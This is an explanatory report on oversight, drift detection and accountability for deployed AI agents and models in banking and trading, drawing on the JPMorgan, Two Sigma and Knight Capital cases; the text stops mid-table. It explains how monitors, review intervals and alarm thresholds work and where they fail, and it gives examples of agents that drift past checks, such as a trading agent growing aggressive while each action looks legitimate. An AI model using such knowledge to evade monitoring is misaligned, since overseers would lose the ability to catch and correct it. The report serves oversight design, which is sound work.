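# Human oversight, behavioural drift and accountability for deployed AI agents: the record of monitoring in finance and other regulated sectors

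## Review intervals, drift and accountability: what they mean and how they interact

Human oversight of systems that decide or act automatically means putting people in a position to notice when those systems go wrong and to correct or stop them. Banks, brokers, hospitals and vehicle makers practised it well before the current generation of AI because laws or regulators required it. Many of them now also run AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over several steps and act through tools or accounts rather than only producing text. For example, a program that reads a bank customer's complaint, looks up the card transaction and sends the refund is an AI agent, but a chatbot that only explains the bank's refund policy is not.

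For oversight, what software has the power to do matters more than how sophisticated it is. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates US national banks, issued *Super Intelligence* (2026) on 4 November. The framework is meant to help OCC examiners assess how banks use AI, which the agency now calls "super intelligence". In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

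### Who checks, and when

The review interval is the time, or the number of actions, between two occasions on which a person checks a system. It can be as short as one action, as when a human in the loop must approve each output or action before it takes effect. A human on the loop watches the system act by itself and has the power and the practical means to stop it. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives almost the same definitions, including the "practical ability to intervene". The usual means of stopping a system is a kill switch, a control that halts its actions at once.

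Approving every action gets harder as agents do more. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats it as impossible for long chains of actions, and adds batch review to the options, where a person reviews a set of actions together. None of these arrangements guarantees that the person notices anything. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable, and that long use of automation wears down the skills an overseer needs. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) reports that a UK parliamentary committee reached a similar view in September 2026, finding that a human's mere presence does not count as meaningful involvement. Crick adds that the reviewer must have permission and practical power to act in the time available.

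Bank supervisors have long distinguished model validation from ongoing monitoring. In validation, people independent of the developers check that a model suits its purpose. Monitoring repeatedly measures the deployed system against set limits between validations. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), validation generally comes before first use, while monitoring tracks whether the model still performs as expected when products, clients or markets change. The document also describes outcomes analysis, which compares the model's outputs with what later happened. The guidance sets no frequency for these checks, and it does not cover generative or agentic AI, though the terms apply to them well enough.

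Oversight is shared between the provider, which makes the model or system, and the deployer, which uses it and usually bears the regulatory duty. A bank that rents a language model from an AI company is a deployer, and it may never see the code, the training data or the method. The Federal Reserve still treats validation and monitoring of a vendor's model as sound practice for the bank. The deployer is therefore often responsible for monitoring a system it knows less about than the provider does.

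### Four sources of drift

Behavioural drift is a change in what a deployed system does, whatever the cause. Identifying a change requires a point of comparison, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) defines drift as divergence from an explicit reference, such as a goal, a plan or a policy. The detection delay is the time from the start of a harmful change until someone responsible recognises it, so an automatic alert that nobody reads does not end the delay.

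Inputs can change while the software stays the same. Suppose a bank fits a credit-scoring model to borrowers from years of low interest rates. Rates rise, applicants arrive with larger repayments, and the same formula now approves people who will default. The bank can see the new mix of applicants at once but learns about the defaults much later.

The model can change too, often because the provider updates it. Suppose a bank uses a rented language model to sort complaints by urgency, and the provider releases a new version under the same name. Complaints that used to go to the fraud desk now go to the general queue. The bank's change records have no entry for the update because the provider made it.

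A deployer can change an agent's behaviour without changing the model, by editing the agent's instructions or giving it different tools. For example, an operations manager might add a line telling a payment-disputes agent to close cases within a day, and the agent might then start granting refunds it used to query. Edits like this take minutes and may look too small to report.

Finally, people can change what they use a system for. For example, loan officers might gradually come to read a tool's summaries of loan files as recommendations to lend. The summaries may be as accurate as ever, so measuring their accuracy will reveal little about this change. Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, even a sound, accurate model can carry high risk if someone misapplies it, and a new use calls for further analysis and a review of the existing controls.

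The kind of review that might find drift depends on the drift's source. The deployer knows when instructions change, so it can review the system then instead of waiting for the next scheduled review. It may not know when a provider makes an update. Inputs and uses change gradually. Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC framework lists similar triggers for revisiting privacy questions: a change of model, provider, data or purpose. The list omits instructions and tools, although the framework elsewhere suggests new documentation after any material change.

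Agents are harder to monitor for drift because they adapt by design. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the model-risk department of the British bank Barclays, gives the example of a trading agent that grows steadily more aggressive while each action still looks legitimate. The paper proposes keeping a separate baseline for each goal. The monitor compares the agent's current mix and order of actions with the baseline for its goal, and raises an alert when the pattern changes but the goal has not. The full system, of which drift detection is one part, caught 99.81% of violations across 1,033 scenarios. But language models generated the scenarios and logs and also judged the results, so the figure is weak evidence about live agents. The paper calls for validation in production.

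### What a review interval costs

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists how often a person should review a deployed system as an open question. The paper gathered the views of more than 250 workshop participants for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A simple model at least shows what the right interval depends on.

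Suppose a person reviews a system every T days, at a cost of c dollars per review. Harmful drift starts at random, λ times a day on average, and then costs h dollars a day until someone detects it. At each review, the reviewer detects an existing drift with probability p.

Drift that starts at a random moment starts, on average, halfway between two reviews, so the next review is T/2 days away. It takes 1/p reviews on average to catch the drift, and each one after the first adds another T days. The mean delay is therefore T/2 + (1/p − 1)T, which simplifies to

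mean delay = T(1/p − 1/2).

Reviews cost c/T a day. Drift costs λ (how often it starts) times h (what it costs a day) times the mean delay. Together:

cost per day ≈ c/T + λhT(1/p − 1/2).

A short interval makes the review term large and a long interval makes the harm term large. The total is lowest where the two are equal, which gives

best T = √(c / (λh(1/p − 1/2))).

Suppose a review costs $2,000, drift occurs on average once every hundred days (λ = 0.01), and undetected drift causes $10,000 of harm a day. If reviews always detect drift, the best interval between them is √40, or 6.3 days, and the mean delay before detection is 3.2 days. If reviews miss drift half the time, the best interval is 3.7 days and the mean delay is 5.5 days. The firm with the weaker reviewers pays for nearly twice as many reviews but finds drift later, and its total cost is about $1,095 a day, compared with $632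 for the firm whose reviews never miss.

Setting the review interval T to twice its best value raises the total cost by only a quarter. An error in p is more serious, and p is the number firms are least likely to have measured.

The model assumes that drift is rare, harm is constant, and reviews are independent of one another. Drift is rare in the example, with about a 6% chance in any one interval. The first assumption fails for a system that changes every few days, because a second change can occur before anyone has found the first.

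Constant harm is a shakier assumption. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) presents a related model for choosing what share of an agent's actions to leave unreviewed. The model is conceptual and not estimated from data. In it, harm per action rises with the unreviewed share because errors feed into later actions that are also unreviewed. For a low-stakes agent, with harm per action about a third of the cost of a review, the best share to leave unreviewed is 78%. Without the feedback between errors, the same agent would need no review. Growing harm also shortens the best review interval. If daily harm starts at zero and rises by $10,000 each day, the best interval for a perfect reviewer falls from 6.3 days to 3.9.

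The formula's answer is useless when harm builds up at machine speed. If drift does $10,000 of harm a minute, the other numbers stay the same and reviews are perfect, the best review interval is four hours, and the average drift still runs for two hours and costs $1.2 million. Only an automatic limit on what the system may do helps in such cases, as the broker Knight Capital found in 2012, when faulty trading software did its damage faster than any human review could have caught it. However, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that kill switches and rollbacks may fail once an agent has taken irreversible actions, and Wang and colleagues point out that stopping a trading agent halfway can leave its positions unhedged.

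Independence between reviews is probably the weakest of the assumptions. The formula assumes that a review is just as likely to catch a drift that earlier reviews missed. But suppose reviewers always catch half of the possible drifts and never catch the other half, because their checklist does not cover them. The average p is still 0.5, but the mean delay has no limit. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a controlled study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent seem to have had a very similar problem. They felt confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of gathering evidence about the particular work, so more reviews of the same kind would not have helped them much.

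The probability that a review catches drift, p, also depends on the interval between reviews, T. According to *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), review quality can fall when approval requests become too frequent or too hurried. Suppose a firm replaces a thorough $2,000 review every 6.3 days with a quick $200 review every day, and each quick review has a one in ten chance of catching drift. The mean delay before drift is caught rises from 3.2 days to 9.5, and the total cost rises from $632 a day to $1,150.

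A firm can estimate p by planting known errors and counting how many its reviewers find. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists this seeded-error detection rate as something to track, along with the age of the approval queue and the number of approvals an hour. It also proposes a maximum load per reviewer. If the load exceeds that limit, the firm has to slow the system down, pause low-priority agents or add people. Planted errors only test for failures that someone has already thought of, so the estimate is likely to be too high.

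### Why frequent review can still be slow

Even a careful reviewer who checks cases every day may need months to notice drift, because a small change in an error rate is hard to see in a small sample. Suppose an agent normally gets 1% of cases wrong and drift doubles this to 2%. How many cases must a person check to detect the change?

NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page of its statistics handbook, gives the formula for a one-sided test:

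N ≥ [(z₁₋α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₁₋β √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / δ]².

Here p₀ is the normal error rate, p₁ the drifted rate and δ the difference between them. The z values come from the normal distribution and set how often the test may err. The first is 1.645 for a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the second is 0.842 for an 80% chance of catching a real change (the test's power). With p₀ = 0.01 and p₁ = 0.02, N is about 790 cases, which would take a reviewer 79 days at ten cases a day. An optional correction that NIST describes adds 100 cases, or ten days.

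The number is so large because errors are rare whether or not the system has drifted. In 790 cases, the healthy system should make about 8 errors and the drifted one about 16. With much smaller samples, the two counts overlap too often to tell the systems apart. NIST's example, a rise from 10% to 20%, needs only 102 cases, even at 90% power.

With T at one day and p at 1, the interval formula promises a mean delay of half a day. The formula is not wrong, but a daily check of ten cases does not have a p anywhere near 1 against a change this small. At $10,000 a day, the 79 days would cost $790,000. Checking a hundred cases a day would bring the wait down to eight days, so here the number of cases matters far more than how often someone opens the file. (A single enormous error is another matter. Nobody needs a significance test to notice a payment of ten million dollars to the wrong account.)

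All this assumes that the reviewer can tell a right answer from a wrong one at the time of review, which is often impossible. Rao and colleagues report that true answers in live use tend to be late, expensive or unavailable. A loan that will default looks like any other loan in its first month, and the 79 days start only once outcomes begin to come in.

### Control charts and cumulative-sum tests

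The test above is designed to be run once, but a firm that monitors a system wants to check it repeatedly. If the firm ran a new test at the 5% level every day, it would get a false alarm about every twenty days. Factories have long used control charts to deal with this problem.

A Shewhart chart plots each new measurement against limits, usually three standard deviations either side of the normal average, and signals when a point falls outside them. For the agent above, with ten checked cases a day, the upper limit is just over one error, so two errors in a day trigger the alarm. This happens about once in 234 days when the system is healthy. At a 2% error rate, the alarm still takes about 62 days on average. *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lecture slides (Bourazas, 2026), explains that the signal depends on the current observation alone. This works well for large, abrupt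 shifts, but it leaves out the recent history in which a small, persistent shift would show.

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, keeps the history. It holds a running score and updates it with every measurement:

new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + measurement − normal average − slack).

The slack is a small allowance for noise. While the system behaves normally, the slack pulls the score back towards zero. After a shift the excesses pile up, and the test signals when the score crosses a threshold. With a slack of half a standard deviation and a threshold of five, a shift of one standard deviation adds about half a unit each time, so the alarm should come after roughly ten samples. JMP, a maker of statistical software, publishes average figures for exactly these settings:

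| Shift in the average (standard deviations) | Samples until a Shewhart chart signals | Samples until a CUSUM signals |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

CUSUM detects small shifts several times faster than the simple Shewhart chart and gives fewer false alarms. For shifts above about 2.5 standard deviations, the Shewhart chart performs better. These figures are for sudden jumps, but much drift is gradual. In a small simulation of slow linear drift, *GeomHerd* (2026) set both methods to the same false-alarm rate and found a median delay of 28 steps for CUSUM and 49 for Shewhart. CUSUM's advantage is smaller in that case but still useful.

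Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) proves that, for its own detector, the mean time between false alarms grows at least exponentially with the threshold. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) has a result showing that the delay grows at most linearly. In theory, a slightly higher threshold should therefore make false alarms much rarer while adding little delay.

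Drift detection works less well in practice. *KAISEN* (2026) injected drift into the monitoring of clinical risk models and tested thresholds of 4, 6 and 8 standard deviations across 48 runs. Higher thresholds produced fewer false alarms but longer delays, and no threshold caught the drift in every run. The average delay excludes the missed runs, which makes high thresholds look faster than they are. *KAISEN* recommends no default threshold and advises each hospital to weigh the clinical harm from delay against the work created by false alarms, which is the same trade-off between h and c.

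A chart also needs a healthy period to set its baseline, and language models may not have one. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), performance declined as conversation history built up, starting at the first turn, before any baseline could be set. Even when the experiment was changed to remove this background decline, a CUSUM rule developed on one model and applied unchanged to two others caught only 6 of 18 drifting dialogues in the first and 1 of 18 in the second. A simple threshold on a different measure caught 11 and 16, but it also raised false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 dialogues without drift. An alarm tuned on one model therefore seems unreliable on another, which is a problem for deployers whose providers replace models.

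### Owners, payers and records

When drift has done harm, people ask who was accountable, and they may mean quite different things by it.

Accountability in advance means that the firm has already named an accountable person, an individual who is answerable for a system or business area. The Federal Reserve's guidance treats identifying the individuals responsible for each key activity, from development to ongoing monitoring, as part of sound governance. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, turns this into a test for agents by asking whether a bank could name the human answerable for every agent in its critical processes without first making a phone call. Naming someone settles whose job it is to set T, find out what p is and read the alarms, but it does not make the agent any safer.

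Liability determines who pays after a failure, and the person named as owner may pay nothing. Morrison Foerster reads the OCC framework as leaving a bank's underlying legal obligations unchanged when it uses AI. If the provider's new model misroutes a fraud complaint, the bank still owes the customer whatever it owed before. Whether the bank can recover that money from the provider depends largely on their contract.

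Traceability is the ability to reconstruct what happened. Agents make this hard because one task can run through several models, tools and companies, each with its own logs. Rao and colleagues list fragmented logging among the barriers to monitoring. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends tools that let staff search and summarise the traces of many agents together.

A firm can have any one of these without the others. When the payment-disputes agent began to grant refunds too freely, the bank may have had a named head of disputes and may have accepted the loss. But if nobody kept the old instructions or recorded which model version was running, the bank cannot tell whether the line the manager added or a provider's update caused the change, so it has no case against the provider and no clear idea of what to fix.

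Detection delay makes this worse because records expire. If a firm needs 79 days to establish that an error rate has doubled but deletes its agent logs after 30, the logs from the day the drift began are gone before anyone knows to look for them.

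## Periodic model review: US bank rules, JPMorgan's risk model and Two Sigma

The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers usually call SR 11-7, set a default for large US banks of checking each model at least once a year. The regulators withdrew it in April 2026 and put nothing as definite in its place. Two failures, at JPMorgan Chase in 2012 and at the investment adviser Two Sigma a decade later, give some idea of what a yearly check can catch.

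### What the 2011 guidance asked of banks

The 2011 guidance defined a model broadly as any quantitative method that uses statistics, economics, finance or mathematics to turn data into estimates. Banks use such models to approve loans, value securities and work out how much capital they need. The regulators wanted each bank to keep a firm-wide inventory of its models, with each one's purpose, inputs, restrictions and last update. They also wanted the inventory to name the people responsible and give the dates of completed and planned validations, so that overdue validations would be easy to spot.

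Under the guidance, validators should generally be independent of a model's developers and users and have no stake in the result of the validation. The regulators wanted "effective challenge", which requires incentive, competence and influence. Influence is the easiest to overlook, but without it a validator may find a serious error and still be unable to stop a trading desk from using the model. The guidance therefore gave risk-control staff the authority to restrict a model's use.

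A full validation had three parts. Validators first examined the model's design and the evidence behind it. The second part, ongoing monitoring, started on the day the model went live. Staff were to verify the model's inputs, compare its results with a benchmark model's and track overrides, the cases where someone ignores or reverses the model's output. A high override rate often means that a model needs rework. It is also a useful sign of drift, because staff can count overrides before the true outcome is known.

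The last part was outcomes analysis, which the regulators illustrated with value at risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose over a set period in normal conditions. With a one-day VaR at the 95% level, losses should exceed the estimate on about one trading day in twenty. Back-testing means counting how often they do. For models that forecast years ahead, such as those for loan defaults, the regulators also recommended early-warning measures, since a proper back-test would take too long.

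The Federal Reserve and OCC expected banks to review each model at least once a year to decide whether it was working and whether the existing validation was still good enough. That review could simply affirm earlier work, so a bank could meet the annual standard without retesting the model. The agencies also called it good practice to repeat the full validation "at some fixed interval", without naming one, and wanted material changes validated whenever they occurred.

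The guidance also contained a short passage on change control. Only approved people should be able to alter a model's code, and the bank should log every change so that auditors can check it. The passage singled out spreadsheets and other user-built tools as especially risky. This passage got much less attention than the annual review, but it is more directly relevant to what went wrong at both firms.

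### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) jointly replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, SR 26-2. They also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering and the OCC's model risk handbook for examiners, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The loosening had begun in 2025, when the OCC told community banks that they did not have to validate their models every year, according to the bulletin that announced the new guidance, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

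| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Review at least annually | Varies with the model's purpose, method, changes and data |
| Banks | All banks the two agencies supervised, in proportion to size | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets |
| Inventory | Banks should maintain one | Common industry practice |
| Change control | Restrict who can alter code and log every change | No equivalent passage |
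| Spreadsheets | Especially prone to model risk | Simple arithmetic in them does not count as a model |
| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Outside the scope |

Banks are to match the intensity of their checks to each model's materiality instead of following a yearly minimum. Materiality depends on the model's purpose and on exposure, which is how much of the bank's business relies on the output, measured for instance by portfolio size. A model that helps a bank manage its financial risk or meet a regulatory requirement generally counts as riskier than one that does neither. For a model it considers immaterial, a bank may do little more than keep it on a list, monitor its performance and watch for signs that it is becoming material.

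The 2011 guidance was not a law either, but its covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), offered it to supervisors for assessing how banks managed their models. The new document sets no enforceable standard, and a bank that departs from it will not face supervisory criticism for doing so. A footnote adds that regulators may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. An examiner who objects to a bank's model checks therefore has to argue that the practice is unsafe, not just that the bank ignored the guidance.

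In another footnote, the Federal Reserve says that generative and agentic AI models are "novel and rapidly evolving" and so "not within the scope of this guidance". For any system the guidance does not cover, a bank's own "risk management and governance practices should guide the determination of appropriate governance and controls". Older kinds of AI, such as a machine-learning model that scores loan applications, remain in scope. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell concludes that generative and agentic tools are still subject to oversight, since the expectations that apply to banks in general still apply to them. That is probably right as a matter of law, but it gives a bank very little help in deciding how often to check an agent.

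### JPMorgan's new risk model

JPMorgan's chief investment office managed the bank's surplus deposits and also traded credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether companies default on their debts. Its derivatives positions grew from $4 billion at the start of 2011 to $51 billion at the end of the year and $157 billion on 30 March 2012, according to *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), the record of a hearing held by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The trades lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012.

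In January 2012 the growing positions pushed VaR over the limit for the whole bank. The office was already preparing a new VaR model, and one internal email that month recommended keeping up the pressure on "our friends in Model Validation". Another put the office's VaR at more than $115 million under the old model and about $76 million under the new one. Its author expected approval on Monday 30 January, with the new figures applying from the previous Friday, and wrote that "Limit issues should therefore cease beginning from Monday."

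They got their approval, and the bank later published a first-quarter average VaR of $67 million for the office. In May it went back to the old model and recalculated the average as $129 million.

The new model, built by someone who had not built a VaR model before, had passed an independent review. JPMorgan's own task force, which reported on the losses in January 2013, found that the reviewers had required only limited back-testing. The reviewers knew that staff ran the calculation by copying data between spreadsheets by hand, and they considered this prone to error. They approved the model anyway, on the understanding that the office would automate the process, but it never did.

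One of the spreadsheets contained a wrong formula, which lowered VaR, according to Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013). The model used the day-to-day movements of certain rates. It was supposed to divide each change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the change is 10 and the average is 105, so the movement is 9.5%. Dividing by the sum, 210, gives 4.8%. The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so the formula halved every movement, and a portfolio whose prices seem to move half as much looks about half as risky.

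The office had changed the method on purpose and wanted a lower number, so the whole fall in VaR can't be blamed on this formula. The January estimates presumably came from the same faulty spreadsheets, so they don't help much in separating the effect of the formula from that of the new method.

| Date in 2012 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | VaR exceeds the bank-wide limit, and the office presses for approval of its new model |
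| 27–30 January | The new model takes over and reported VaR roughly halves |
| February | Another of the bank's risk measures projects a loss of $6.3 billion over a year, and a senior risk manager dismisses it as "garbage" |
| 20 March | An internal email puts the gap between recorded and likely losses at $600–800 million |
| Late March | The office's management halts the trading |
| 6 April | The Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg report on the size of the positions |
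| 10 April | Internal reports give two figures for the day's loss, $5.7 million and $394.7 million |
| 10 May | The bank discloses the losses and returns to the old VaR model |

The return came 104 days after the switch. "Detection delay" is an odd term for this period, because everyone concerned had asked for the change and knew about it on the first day. They failed to recognise during that time that the new figure was wrong.

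The February projection in the table came within about $100 million of the eventual loss, though this was partly luck, because it covered a full year under severe assumptions. Under SR 11-7, which had been in force for ten months by then, a large discrepancy between a model and a benchmark should have led to an investigation. The regulators had also warned that model users rarely challenge a result that works to their advantage, and the trading unit had just received a model that removed its limit problem.

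Back-testing would probably have caught the error in time, assuming the true VaR was twice the reported one and daily results followed a normal distribution. Losses would then have exceeded the reported figure on about 20.5% of days, compared with 5% for a sound model. A reasonable alarm is four or more such days in 26, which a sound model would trigger about 4% of the time and the faulty one about 81% of the time. The 26 trading days starting on 30 January ended on 6 March, more than two weeks before the office stopped trading.

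In practice the test would probably have done worse, because back-testing compares VaR with the profits and losses that traders report, and the reported losses were too small. According to an internal email from April, the office had valued its positions at "the most advantageous levels". A test that relies on the traders' own figures can miss growing losses, so someone independent has to check the prices too.

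Most of the penalties fell on the bank. In September 2013 JPMorgan agreed to pay about $920 million to US and British regulators. The head of the chief investment office left and gave up two years' pay, and the board halved the chief executive's pay for 2012. US prosecutors charged two former traders with hiding losses, but dropped the case in 2017. These penalties mostly concerned the bank's controls and the valuation of the trades, and only in small part the spreadsheet formula.

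### Two Sigma's live parameters

Two Sigma, based in New York, invests clients' money largely on the forecasts of computer models. It is not a bank, so SR 11-7 never applied to it. But the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required it, like other registered advisers, to have written compliance policies and review them at least once a year.

Two Sigma kept its models' parameters, the settings that determine how a model turns data into a forecast, in a database that modellers could edit even when the models were already trading. The SEC's order of January 2025 found that employees had recognised this weakness in or before March 2019, and that the firm did not address it until August 2023. At least four annual compliance reviews fell due in that time.

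Between 2021 and 2023, one modeller made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen live models. US prosecutors allege that he weakened a setting meant to keep his models' forecasts distinct from those of the firm's existing models. His models' forecasts then partly duplicated theirs while seeming to add something new, and his pay depended on how valuable his models looked.

These edits led Two Sigma to make trades for its clients that it would not otherwise have made. Some funds did better as a result and others did worse. The firm repaid $165 million to the funds that did worse. The regulators' warning about users and favourable results seems relevant again here, because a fund that beats expectations attracts fewer questions than one that falls short.

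The firm discovered the changes in August 2023, at least nineteen months after they began. Foley's *Parallel SEC Criminal Actions Have Not Gone Away* (2025), a law firm's review of recent cases, reports that the modeller then altered the parameters again to hide what he had done. If that is right, he could still edit live models after the firm had discovered his changes. Two Sigma dismissed him in 2024.

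Two Sigma's two advisory companies agreed to pay $45 million each. The $90 million total also covered an unrelated finding that the firm's separation agreements could discourage departing staff from reporting to the SEC, so it was not a penalty for the model failure alone. In its order, the SEC held the firm responsible for failing to fix a known weakness and failing to supervise its employee. Prosecutors separately charged the employee in September 2025 with wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering, each carrying a maximum of 20 years in prison.

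### Would more frequent reviews have helped?

More frequent reviews would hardly have helped at JPMorgan. The bank used the faulty model for less than four months and dropped it long before its first annual review, which would have come in early 2013. A monthly review would have fallen within that period, but the people who would have carried it out had looked at the model in January 2012, noticed the manual spreadsheets and approved it. In the earlier formula, the problem was the very low probability p that a review would find the fault, not the interval T, and repeating the same review would not have raised p.

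A different kind of review might have worked. A reviewer who put the rates 100 and 110 through the spreadsheet and did the same calculation by hand would have seen the mistake within minutes. The reviewers could also have withheld approval until the office automated the calculation. Access control would not have prevented the mistake, because the office had permission to make the change. A log would have recorded the new formula but would not have shown that it was wrong.

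Two Sigma is a harder case. The firm lost track of what its live models were doing. A check comparing their parameters with the approved ones would have found the edits whenever it was run. If the $165 million of harm built up evenly over the period, it came to between $170,000 and $275,000 a day. With a perfect annual check, the edits would have gone undetected for six months on average and caused $30–50 million of harm. A monthly check would have reduced that to about $3–4 million. Checking more often therefore limits the harm, provided that the reviewer looks at the live settings.

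An ordinary model review may not include that step. Reviewers tend to start from a model's documents and test results, which describe the approved version, so even weekly reviews could miss every edit made after approval.

The simpler remedy was to stop modellers from writing to the live database without a second person's approval. Failing that, a program could have compared the live parameters with the approved ones every night and reported any difference. Logs alone are a weaker protection, because they help only if someone checks them against approvals and the person making the changes cannot alter them. Two Sigma clearly lacked access control, and had known this for more than two years before the tampering probably began.

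### The case for the looser approach, and the case against

The argument for dropping a uniform annual review follows from the formula for the best interval between reviews. All else equal, that interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the harm a faulty model does each day. If a yearly review is exactly right for one model, a model that could do a hundred times as much damage needs a review about every five weeks, and one that could do a hundredth as much needs one every ten years. A single yearly minimum uses up validators' time on models that hardly matter, and it may encourage a bank to think that once a year is enough for models that matter a lot.

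Neither failure above counts in favour of the annual rule. JPMorgan was subject to it and Two Sigma had its own annual duty, and in both cases the problem was what people checked and what they did about it. The regulators can also reasonably say that validators have limited time, and that a bank that reviews fewer models can review them properly. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consulting firm CRA, describes the change as a move to governance based on materiality, which is roughly what the formula recommends. However, SR 11-7 already let banks scale their efforts to a model's importance, and its annual review could be very light, so the change may save less time than it appears to.

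A judgement about whether a model is material can go out of date. JPMorgan's credit positions grew almost fortyfold in fifteen months, so a rating of the related models based on the portfolio's size at the start of 2011 would have been far too low by the spring of 2012. Under the 2026 guidance, banks should watch for immaterial models that become material, but the guidance sets no deadline for checking.

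By the formula, wrongly giving a ten-year interval to the model that needs a yearly review costs the bank ten times as much as the opposite mistake of reviewing a trivial model every year when every ten years would do. This is a decent argument for keeping some maximum interval as insurance, even if one year is too short for many models.

Removing the passage on change control is harder to defend. Most large banks will surely still restrict access and keep logs, but the new guidance no longer includes an instruction to do so. Two Sigma's clients lost money because the firm lacked this kind of control. The treatment of spreadsheets is also worrying. A VaR model would still count as a model under the 2026 definition because it rests on statistical theory. But the formula that went wrong at JPMorgan was a subtraction and a division in a spreadsheet, and a bank could now convince itself that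 such a spreadsheet is simple arithmetic and needs no validation.

The 2026 guidance also says a bank may use a model before its validation is complete, for example because of "an urgent business need". The bank should then take more care over the model's limitations and add controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring. JPMorgan's chief investment office would have described its own need as urgent in January 2012. SR 11-7 also allowed early use, but its example was a lack of data.

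There is a fair case for leaving AI agents out. Detailed rules written in early 2026 might have quickly become outdated, and the OCC promised that the agencies would soon ask banks and others how they use AI. In July, CRA still described that request as planned. American Banker's contributor complained that the regulators had left bankers to sort out agentic AI themselves. In November, the OCC issued its framework for examiners, *Super Intelligence*.

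SR 26-2 excludes the systems that are easiest to change. A modeller at Two Sigma had to know which number in a database to edit, whereas a manager may only need to add a line to an agent's instructions, as in the earlier example of the payment-disputes agent. A bank that reviews its agents once a year but does not control who can edit those instructions has much the same weakness that Two Sigma's employees noticed in 2019.

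## Automated trading: Knight Capital, Citigroup and real-time controls

Banks review their models every few months or years. Brokers whose software sends orders straight to an exchange need faster checks, because a fault can leave them holding billions of dollars of unwanted shares within minutes. US and European regulators therefore require these firms to check orders automatically before sending them and to have people monitor trading. Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup's London broker in 2022 were subject to rules of this kind, and both had people at their screens when their trading failures occurred.

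### Knight Capital and the eighth server

Knight was a US broker involved in about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, took each customer's order and sent it to exchanges as one or more smaller orders. The SEC described what went wrong with the router in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settled order whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

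On 1 August 2012 the New York Stock Exchange opened a new programme for small investors' orders, and Knight had written new router code so its customers could join. The code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers. The new code reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on.

Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg could no longer detect when an order had been filled, so it would not stop if it ran.

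Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

The first sign of trouble came at 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when some orders for early trading passed through the router and an internal system began emailing a group of staff about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

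When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into millions of smaller ones, which led to over 4 million executions in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading. The firm eventually lost more than $460 million.

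Senior staff noticed the growing positions when the market opened. They were using PMON, a monitoring tool that gave no automatic alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account holding the positions also held trades from several other sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the positions came from. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. During the search, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which made those servers run Power Peg as well.

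Knight therefore seems to have noticed that something was wrong quite early. It spent most of the 45 minutes trying to find out what.

### What a minute was worth

Knight Capital's loss of $460 million in 45 minutes averaged $10.2 million a minute. At that rate, stopping the router ten minutes sooner would have saved $102 million.

The average probably overstates the cost of the early minutes and understates that of the later ones. Knight had to get rid of its positions at prices its own orders had distorted, and a bigger position generally means a worse price. If the loss on each share grows in proportion to the size of the position, and the position grows steadily, the total loss grows with the square of the time:

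loss after t minutes ≈ $460 million × (t/45)².

| Router stopped after | Loss at an even rate | Loss if it grows with the square of time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $10 million | $0.2 million |
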